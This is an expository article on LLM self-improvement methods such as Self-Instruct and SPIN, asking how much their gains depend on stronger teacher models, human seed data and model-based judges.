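# Do Self-Rewarding, Self-Play and Same-Size AI Feedback Work Without a Stronger Teacher?

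## Where a stronger model can enter a training pipeline

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. For years this second stage depended on people to write example answers and compare the model's attempts, which is slow and expensive. Since about 2022, researchers have had the model do some of this work itself. The model writes exercises, answers them and grades the answers, and its developers train it on the result. Researchers call these methods self-improvement, self-play or self-rewarding training.

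A method with "self" in its name may still use another model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on scores it gave to its own answers and reported that it improved from round to round, but a different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. The name doesn't tell us whether the method needed that help. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an iterative process that runs without continuous human supervision, and it allows teacher models, critics and reward models inside the loop. A model that repeatedly learned from GPT-4's verdicts on its answers would meet this definition. The definition is sensible for an engineer who wants to save labour, but it is little use for finding out whether a model can improve without a stronger model to learn from.

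Support is anything a training run takes from people or from models other than the one being trained. A stronger teacher is a model that is more capable than the one being trained and supplies prompts, answers, preference labels or training for a judge. A method can need people but no stronger teacher, so human support and support from a stronger teacher have to be counted separately.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

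Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which are a good reference case because people were involved in nearly every stage of their training.

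The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, SFT adjusts the model to reduce $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. This stage used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt. Any two ranked answers form a preference pair, with one marked as better. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, and contractors rated the finished assistant.

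The usual way to turn preference pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference, as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that under this assumption one can skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, gives each answer a score $s$ that measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability, and then minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ built from the scores of the two answers in each pair:

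$$s(y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$.
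- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how tightly the training holds the model to the reference.

At the start the two models are identical, every score is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the term inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. The formula is the same whether a contractor, GPT-4 or the model itself picks the winner.

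When a model supplies the verdicts on answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic. The model is called a judge, and it is a language model prompted to compare two answers or to score one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, use a judge in both ways. In the first, they show it a text and two candidate answers, then train a reward model on the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2". They describe this as a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the second, they ask the judge to score an answer from 1 to 10 and use the score directly as the reward.

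A pipeline can also combine human and model feedback. Bai and colleagues used a model, guided by roughly ten written principles, to label harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. They then trained a single reward model on both sets of labels.

### Eight entry points

The earliest entry point is the pretraining text. People wrote the web pages, books and code behind today's models, so every model depends on human work here, directly or indirectly. A stronger model can help select the text. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus whose makers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade pages for educational value and trained a filter on the grades. A stronger model can also write some of the text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the late phase of pretraining, when developers switch to smaller and better data. It lists instruction data,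 including dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, among the usual ingredients. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in this phase of training the model they released as Olmo 3 Base. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further, with a wholly synthetic corpus that builds instruction following and answer formats into pretraining. Starting from a base model is therefore weaker evidence that no stronger model was involved than it was in the time of GPT-3.

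A stronger model can also enter through the instruction tuning of the starting checkpoint, the model from which a self-improvement run begins. Tuning on human demonstrations passes on the skill of the people who wrote them, while tuning on a stronger model's answers is a form of distillation that passes on that model's habits and some of its reasoning. Papers usually report the gain over the starting checkpoint, which excludes anything the checkpoint had already learned from a teacher. That earlier learning may still have made the gain possible, for instance if the teacher's answers showed the model what a good answer looks like.

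Prompts contain no answers, but they determine which tasks a model trains on and how hard those tasks are. Ouyang and colleagues needed contractors to write the first prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to the older models; later, most prompts came from customers. Customer prompts show what people actually want. A stronger model can produce any number of prompts, but they reflect its estimate of what people want.

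Reference answers are a much richer form of support because each one contains a complete worked response. When people write them, cost and the writers' ability set the limit. If a stronger model writes them, training on them is again distillation, this time inside the loop. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) takes its reference answers from UltraChat, a set of dialogues made with OpenAI's models.

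A preference label carries far less information. A plain verdict on one pair is at most one bit, though tens of thousands of them add up. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that people find comparing two answers easier than writing one, while for a language model the comparison can take more computation because it has to read both answers first. If the goal is to please people, human labels sample that goal directly, with some noise, while a model's labels only estimate it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI judge as a proxy for the human preference probability and warns that bias or overconfidence in the proxy can distort the training objective.

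The judge may also have been trained with outside help. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to choose which of a model's practice verdicts it should learn from. A stronger model can write the practice verdicts instead, and the judge then inherits that model's standards, including the bad ones. Even a judge with no special training has been instruction-tuned and works from a scoring guide that a person probably wrote.

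Outside judgment can also enter through the choice of checkpoint, which is easy to overlook. Developers save many versions of the model during a run and keep one. If people or a stronger model compare the versions, their judgment determines when to stop and which version to keep, even though no label enters the training loss. This adds far less information than a set of reference answers would. It matters most when the loop eventually goes wrong, because someone then has to notice and stop the run in time.

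The last stage is final scoring, where a stronger model is not a teacher because the weights no longer change. It can still distort the measured gain. Sharma and colleagues deliberately use the same model as critic during training and as evaluator afterwards, so their scores measure how well a trained model matches that evaluator's preferences. A panel of people might rank the answers differently. If developers repeat the scoring and keep whichever checkpoint does best, they are using final scoring to select a checkpoint.

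### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

Two benchmarks recur in this literature, and both use a model to score answers. AlpacaEval gives 805 fixed instructions to the tested model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means parity with the baseline. Some papers, including Sharma and colleagues', use an older GPT-3 model as the baseline, so win rates from different papers may not be comparable.

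*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. GPT-4 typically grades the answers out of ten.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts match human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But model judges tend to favor long answers. When the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Length can still strongly affect AlpacaEval scores. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for as much detail as possible instead of a concise answer, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Any method that makes a model wordier can therefore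 show a gain on plain AlpacaEval, even if the answers are no better.

They correct for length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. In the same experiment, this narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Lee and colleagues caution that longer answers may sway human evaluators too.

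### Same size, same capability, same checkpoint

Some papers address the concern about stronger teachers by using a judge no larger than the model being trained. But parameter count is a poor measure of what a model has learned, so a model of the same size can still be a stronger teacher. For example, some of the reasoning traces used to train the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 came from QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that could already reason at length when Olmo's base model had not yet learned to.

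A teacher is stronger if it is more capable than the model it helps train, but capability is hard to compare because it depends on the task. A model with extra instruction tuning may judge summaries better, but write them worse, than a version of the same model tuned on summaries. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in their same-size experiment on summarisation. The judge and trainee were both the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, but the judge had general instruction tuning and the trainee had learned from Reddit summaries. Lee and colleagues say that this is not strict self-improvement.

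In same-checkpoint feedback, the judge is the model that training starts from, so no other model supplies the verdicts. Lee and colleagues also include such a case, in helpful dialogue. Even with this setup, the checkpoint may have gained its ability to judge from a stronger model used in its training months earlier.

### Taking the support away

An experiment can measure how much a source of support contributed by removing or replacing it and checking how much of the gain remains. The rest of the run should stay fixed, including the starting checkpoint and the final scorer. Sharma and colleagues, for example, keep the prompts constant and change which model writes the answers. Often the support can only be replaced. A run needs prompts, for instance, but the model in training can write them instead of a stronger model. Replacements for human work also have to come from the model in training.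 If GPT-4 replaces the contractors, the experiment can show only that human support was unnecessary, because the run now relies on a stronger model.

Even a careful experiment can miss a stronger model's contribution if it removes only one source of help at a time. If the stronger model's preference labels are removed, the gain may survive because its reference answers are still in the data. The labels may also preserve the gain when only the reference answers are removed. Each then looks unnecessary when tested alone, so only a run without either can show whether the model improved without the stronger model's help.

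## Self-Instruct: a base model trained on instructions it wrote itself

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, on instructions and answers that GPT-3 itself had written. No stronger model supplied prompts, answers or preference labels, but the method did need people to write a small set of examples to start the process.

### From 175 tasks to 52,445

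The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one completed example. One task was to turn down a job offer by email, and another was to convert 85°F to Celsius.

A base model won't reliably follow a request for more tasks, but it will continue a list. The prompt therefore opens with "Come up with a series of tasks" and shows eight numbered instructions, and GPT-3 continues from number nine. Six of the eight come from the human-written seed data, and the other two come from GPT-3's earlier output to add variety.

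Given 31 labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-3 then identifies which new instructions are classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small set of possible answers. For other tasks it works input-first, so if the instruction is to sort a list, GPT-3 writes a list and then sorts it. This worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. For classification tasks it therefore works output-first, choosing the label and then writing an input to match.

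A filter keeps the collection varied. It admits a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much two texts overlap:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{|a|}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{|b|}$$

- $a$ is the new text and $b$ is the text to compare it with. $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths in words.
- $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

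Other rules remove duplicates, very long or very short instructions, and instructions that mention images or graphs. No step checks whether an answer is right. The researchers then fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on the collection. Generating the data cost about $600 and the fine-tuning cost $338.

### What the training achieved

The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, many of them wrong. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% had an instruction that described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct answer, and 54% were valid in every field.

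Training on this material still helped a lot. The main test used 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks with written instructions. GPT-3's ROUGE-L score against the reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, an early model that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from PromptSource, a public collection of datasets with human-written prompts, and that version scored 37.9.

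The researchers then wrote 252 instructions of the kind a user might give, such as help with an email or a program, and graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the self-trained GPT-3's share of acceptable answers came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001's.

To separate the effect of GPT-3's own writing from that of the 175 human-written seed tasks, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on collections of different sizes, the smallest being the seed tasks alone. On the 252 user-style instructions, performance rose consistently as they added generated data and almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, so the generated data did add something beyond the seeds. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off at a few hundred instructions, so most of the rise from 6.8 to 39.9 evidently didn't depend on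 having all 52,445.

### Why untuned GPT-3 scored only 6.8

The starting score is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues found that untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have, which lowers ROUGE-L sharply. Suppose the right answer has five words, and the model writes those words followed by 95 words of rambling. Then $R$ is 1 but $P$ is only 0.05, and the score is about 10 out of 100. If the model had stopped after five words, it would have scored 100.

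The test conditions made the problem worse. During the benchmark, GPT-3 could write up to 1,024 tokens and had no stop sequence, a string of text that ends generation when it appears. When GPT-3 wrote worked examples for training, the researchers limited it to 300 tokens, stopped it at "Task:" and put worked examples in the prompt. Under those conditions, the same untuned model answered correctly 58% of the time, although on tasks it had written itself, which may have been easier.

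T5-LM, an untuned Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 on the same benchmark, nearly four times the score of untuned GPT-3, which is sixteen times its size. The smaller model is unlikely to have had that much more knowledge, so much of GPT-3's later gain was probably elicitation, meaning that training brought out an ability the model already had.

### How little it takes to get answers

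Later experiments support this explanation. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. The resulting model, also called LIMA, met the requirements of 44 out of 50 test prompts. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with users.

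LIMA's examples were still careful demonstrations of good answers to a wide range of questions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried much poorer training data in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. In one experiment, they trained base models on LIMA's answers without the instructions. In another, they trained on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. They also tried using no training at all, only three hand-written rules that adjust a base model's word probabilities as it writes.

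For each version they used length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare its answers with those of the same base model after ordinary tuning on LIMA's data. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| What the base model received | Win rate against the ordinarily tuned version |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% |
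| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on school mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |
| Training on LIMA's answers without the instructions | 43.3% |

A model trained only on poems would write a sensible paragraph about how US states got their names. The chess-trained model was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game.

The three rules are relevant to GPT-3's low starting performance because two of them address the faults in its output, running on and repeating itself. One steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer, and the other penalises tokens the model has already used. The third changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens, for example making "I" and "should" less likely because base models tend to use them to dodge the question. When Hewitt and colleagues dropped the rule about ending, the win rate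 fell from 24.4% to 10.4%.

They also tested whether a base model already connects instructions with suitable answers. They gave Llama-2-7B an instruction and compared the probability of the matching answer with the probability of a good answer to a different instruction. The base model gave the matching answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. So the connection existed before tuning, but the base model gave other text, such as a continuation of the instruction, a higher probability than any good answer.

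Instruction data still has value. A win rate of 24% is far from parity, and the opponent was trained on only about a thousand examples. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives some reason for caution about training on answers alone. In that study, models trained on LIMA with garbled instructions won 48.8% of comparisons against models trained on the normal version, while models trained with empty or random instructions did much worse. Instructions apparently contribute something useful even when people can't read them.

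Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to put a number on how much adaptation a base model needs. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

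- $T$ is the task and $\delta$ is the score to reach.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which the program can use without adding to its length.
- $P$ is a program, $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any examples or new weights inside it.

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest that worked. On IFEval, an automatically checked test of instruction following, programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes brought three base models to the best scores the researchers could get from them, whereas pretraining had used terabytes of text. The checkpoints came from the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's developers added reasoning traces from OpenAI's models, so those traces can't explain the result.

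Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that scores on many tasks keep rising with far more tuning than LIMA used. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and make the target score part of their definition. In their own results, for example, the best IFEval score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a small open model, was 49.6%, while the version with its developers' full post-training reached 70.5%. Some of that difference may come from post-training data made for this kind of test. Even so, it seems to take little tuning to get a base model to answer at all, but more to get it to answer well.

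Repeating Self-Instruct today would be less informative, because base models now differ so much in what they have already learned. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the small Ministral 3 base model treating an instruction as text to continue, much as GPT-3 did. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5 base models can follow instructions while Gemma-2 base models can't. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral learned from other models' output.

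### Letting a stronger model write the answers

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of a stronger teacher. They kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs, had the more capable InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the answers, and trained GPT-3 on the result. On the 252 user-style instructions, this version did 10 percentage points better than the one trained on GPT-3's own answers. Adding more of GPT-3's own data had almost stopped helping by then, so the pipeline needed better answers. They did not test whether a stronger model would also have written better instructions.

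Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, trained T5-LM on data generated by a method that resembles Self-Instruct and needs only 15 human examples. Their generator was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. To see what the tuned generator contributed to the instructions and to the answers, they compared it with untuned GPT-3 in smaller runs of 2,000 training examples each. T5-LM scored 48.7 on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions when text-davinci-002 wrote everything, 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs, and 4.1 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the answers too.

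Self-Instruct got usable answers out of untuned GPT-3, so the 4.1 doesn't show that a base model needs tuning to produce them. The difference is probably due to the prompting. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction and an input followed by "Output:", with no worked answers to imitate. They found that it often began with the correct answer and then started repeating itself because it couldn't stop. They suggest that cleaning up the outputs might help, but they didn't try it. Self-Instruct had largely dealt with this problem by using worked examples and a stop sequence. The smaller drop, from 48.7 to 44.2, is better evidence of what a tuned generator adds to the instructions themselves.

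The best-known descendant of Self-Instruct, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), relies on a stronger model. It started from the same 175 human-written tasks, but text-davinci-003 wrote the 52,000 new instructions and their answers. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Alpaca is a cheap and effective case of distillation. The researchers didn't train LLaMA on data it had written itself, so we can't tell from this result how much the teacher contributed.

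To compare with LIMA, Zhou and colleagues also trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. People preferred LIMA's answers more often, though it was trained on only 1,000 examples, nearly all from people. Alpaca's answers tend to be short, like its teacher's, which may have counted against it. Still, a small amount of good human writing could evidently replace a large amount of a stronger model's in teaching a model to follow instructions. Other methods, including the self-rewarding training of Yuan and colleagues, have since used Self-Instruct's style of prompting.

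### Human web pages and human rules

Two projects from 2023 tried to get better answers without a stronger model. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took its answers from text people had already written on the web, which contains many passages that would be good answers to the right question. The researchers trained one copy of LLaMA to guess the instruction from an answer, and used it to write instructions for 502,000 web passages. Another copy, trained to follow instructions, rated each pair of instruction and passage out of five. They trained LLaMA on the best pairs, had the improved model rate all the pairs again, and trained once more on the 41,821 it rated highest.

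Both copies learned from 3,200 examples in Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. The researchers used only the top-ranked answers, so the judge learned from answers that people had already selected. The judge was not very precise, but its filtering was essential, because training on unfiltered pairs brought no improvement, however many the researchers added. The filtered pairs alone were no better than the human seed data, and the large gains came from combining the two.

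The 65-billion-parameter version, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Guanaco, trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 71.8%, and LIMA won 62.7%. The web answers were on average about 50% longer than the human seed answers, which may have inflated the margin somewhat, but human raters broadly agreed with the ranking.

Humpback's results also show a small sign of elicitation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, training raised LLaMA's score from 54.8 to 59.0 when the prompt contained no examples. Without any training, adding five examples to the prompt raised the score from 54.8 to 63.4.

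*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the human examples with rules. The researchers used Self-Instruct's 175 tasks and 20 extra prompts to have LLaMA write questions. They then gave LLaMA 16 principles, such as admitting what it doesn't know, and five worked examples in which an assistant notes which principles apply before answering. LLaMA answered its own questions in the same way. The researchers trained the base model on about 259,000 question-answer pairs, with the principles and notes removed, so that it would follow the principles without seeing them in the prompt. In early tests, the trained model's answers were too brief, so they prompted it to elaborate and trained LLaMA again on the longer versions.

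They called the result Dromedary and counted fewer than 300 lines of human contribution. This count excludes 910 question-answer pairs adapted from the Vicuna project to teach the model its identity. These pairs are too few and too narrow to explain much of the improvement. A stronger model may also have influenced Dromedary through the human examples, several of which open with "As an AI language model", a stock ChatGPT phrase.

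Dromedary, which was trained using human-written rules, did better than Alpaca but worse than Vicuna, both of which were trained on data from stronger teachers. GPT-4 rated Dromedary above Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna, which was trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 72% of Dromedary's answers were truthful, compared with 47% for a version of Alpaca of the same size and 84% for Vicuna, which had only a fifth as many parameters.

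### The human part is harder to remove

GPT-3 learned to follow instructions about as well as the first InstructGPT without using a stronger model. Its answers were worse than they could have been with InstructGPT-003's help, and the pipeline had no way to identify which ones were wrong. Li and colleagues partly remedied this with human-written text, and Sun and colleagues with human-written rules.

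All of these projects used some human examples in their loops. People supplied the seed tasks, designed the prompts, chose the stop sequences and wrote the filters, and a base model depends on these more than a tuned one does. The three rules of Hewitt and colleagues come closest to doing without examples, since they contain no answers. But people wrote those rules and adjusted them by trial and error on test questions that GPT-4 had helped to write.

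## SPIN: self-play against a fixed set of reference answers

Self-Instruct was limited to answers the model could write itself. SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, instead starts from a fixed set of good answers and treats the model's own answers as examples of what to avoid. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* introduced it as a way to strengthen a model without new human labels or help from a more advanced model such as GPT-4. SPIN does work without new labels, but in the experiments that made it known, a stronger model had written the good answers.

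### A game with a fixed winner

Both players in SPIN are the same model at different stages of training. The opponent is the model from the end of the last round, and it answers prompts from a fine-tuning dataset that already includes a reference answer for each one. The main player is the model now in training, and it is trained to distinguish the reference answers from the opponent's. When the round ends, the main player becomes the next opponent and writes new answers.

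One could build this with a separate classifier and then train the model to fool it. The researchers avoid the extra model by using the language model's own probabilities as the classifier. They score each answer as DPO does, with the model from the last round as the frozen reference model, so a single loss does both jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

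- $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its reference answer and $y'$ the opponent's answer.
- $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\theta_t}$ is the frozen model from the last round.

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the reference answer as the winner and the model's previous answer as the loser. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a toolkit for training language models, treats the two losses as identical. Ordinary DPO needs someone to compare two answers, but SPIN always treats the reference answer as better than the model's own without comparing them. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) calls the resulting pairs "pseudo" preference data.

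This removes the need for a judge, but it also means the model's answer is treated as worse even when it is just as good. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) gives an example from spreadsheets. If the reference formula is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, both give the same total, yet SPIN trains the model away from its own version. *FormulaSPIN* addresses this by running the formulas and comparing their results, a check that plain SPIN doesn't have.

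### Where the training leads

The SPIN paper also derives what one round does if training reaches the minimum of the loss and the model is flexible enough to represent the result:

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model after round $t$, and $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ is how often the writer of the reference answers would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\propto$ means the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

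Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the reference writer gives A with probability 0.2 and B with 0.8. With $\lambda = 2$ the exponent is a half, so A gets $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.4$ and B gets $0.2 \times \sqrt{0.8/0.2} = 0.4$. After rescaling, the model gives each answer half the time. A second round brings the probabilities to about 0.33 and 0.67, and a third to about 0.26 and 0.74. Further rounds move them closer to 0.2 and 0.8. If they reached those values, the ratio under the square root would be 1 and the model would stop changing.

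SPIN's end point is therefore a model that writes like the reference writer, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes the method as recovering a "demonstration-level policy". This is an important difference from the self-play that inspired SPIN. The SPIN researchers compare their work to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can keep improving after it has passed every human player. Methods in which a model invents and solves its own tasks may be closer to this. SPIN's only standard is the set of reference answers, so improvement stops once the model's answers look just like them.

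By the same formula, if the reference answers were an unselected sample of the starting model's own answers, $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_t$ would be equal from the beginning and the model would have nothing to learn. If a weaker model had written them, training would pull the model towards the weaker one. So, at least in theory, SPIN needs reference answers that are in some way better than the model's own. A developer could have the model write many answers and keep the best, but would then need a way to judge which are best.

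For the real runs, the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to its speed. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the first three rounds and to 5.0 for the last. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, and the model in the example above would overshoot the target and give answer B almost every time. Two passes over the data at a low learning rate presumably change the model far less than that.

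### Who wrote the reference answers

SPIN's reference answers come from UltraChat200k, a subset of about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat. The SPIN paper states that OpenAI's Turbo APIs produced UltraChat's roughly 1.4 million dialogues, yet it repeatedly calls its data human-annotated and describes the opponent as trying to pass for a human.

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced UltraChat, describes how its conversations were generated. Two instances of ChatGPT took turns, one writing the user's questions and the other writing the replies. People wrote the instructions that told the simulated user how to behave. A stronger model therefore wrote the answers that SPIN later treated as human-written, but *NeMo-Aligner* also describes them as human-generated.

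The starting checkpoint, zephyr-7b-sft-full, had learned from the same source. It was a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. *Zephyr* (2023), the paper behind it, calls this kind of training distillation in its subtitle. ChatGPT's answers were thus used twice, first to fine-tune the checkpoint and then as the preferred answer in every self-play comparison.

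The sample answers in the SPIN paper show the teacher's influence. For a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel, the reference answer opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, which was typical of ChatGPT. The starting model's answer said that 55% of commuters drive and 23% take public transport. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer opened with a similar disclaimer and described the options without any figures, which looks like an improvement. But for a question about the economy of Horsham, the model after three rounds wrote the disclaimer and then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place from a supposed PwC report. It seems to have learned to write the disclaimer more reliably than it learned to avoid unsupported figures.

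### Four rounds on UltraChat

For the main experiment, the researchers sampled 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. From the second round on, they trained on the previous round's answers as well as the new ones. They tested the model on MT-Bench and on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six tests of science, common sense, academic knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

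| Model | Leaderboard average | Gain over previous row | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 58.14 | – | 5.94 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
| After round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | – |

The gains shrink from round to round, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model had reached its limit. They may be right, but their settings also slowed the model's learning. They cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and made $\lambda$ fifty times larger for the last one, which ties the model much more closely to its previous version.

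More than three quarters of the total gain came from two of the six tests. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and TruthfulQA rose from 43.73 to 54.90. The score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 60.92 to 59.99. This pattern is easier to explain if SPIN mostly changed how the model answers rather than how much it knows.

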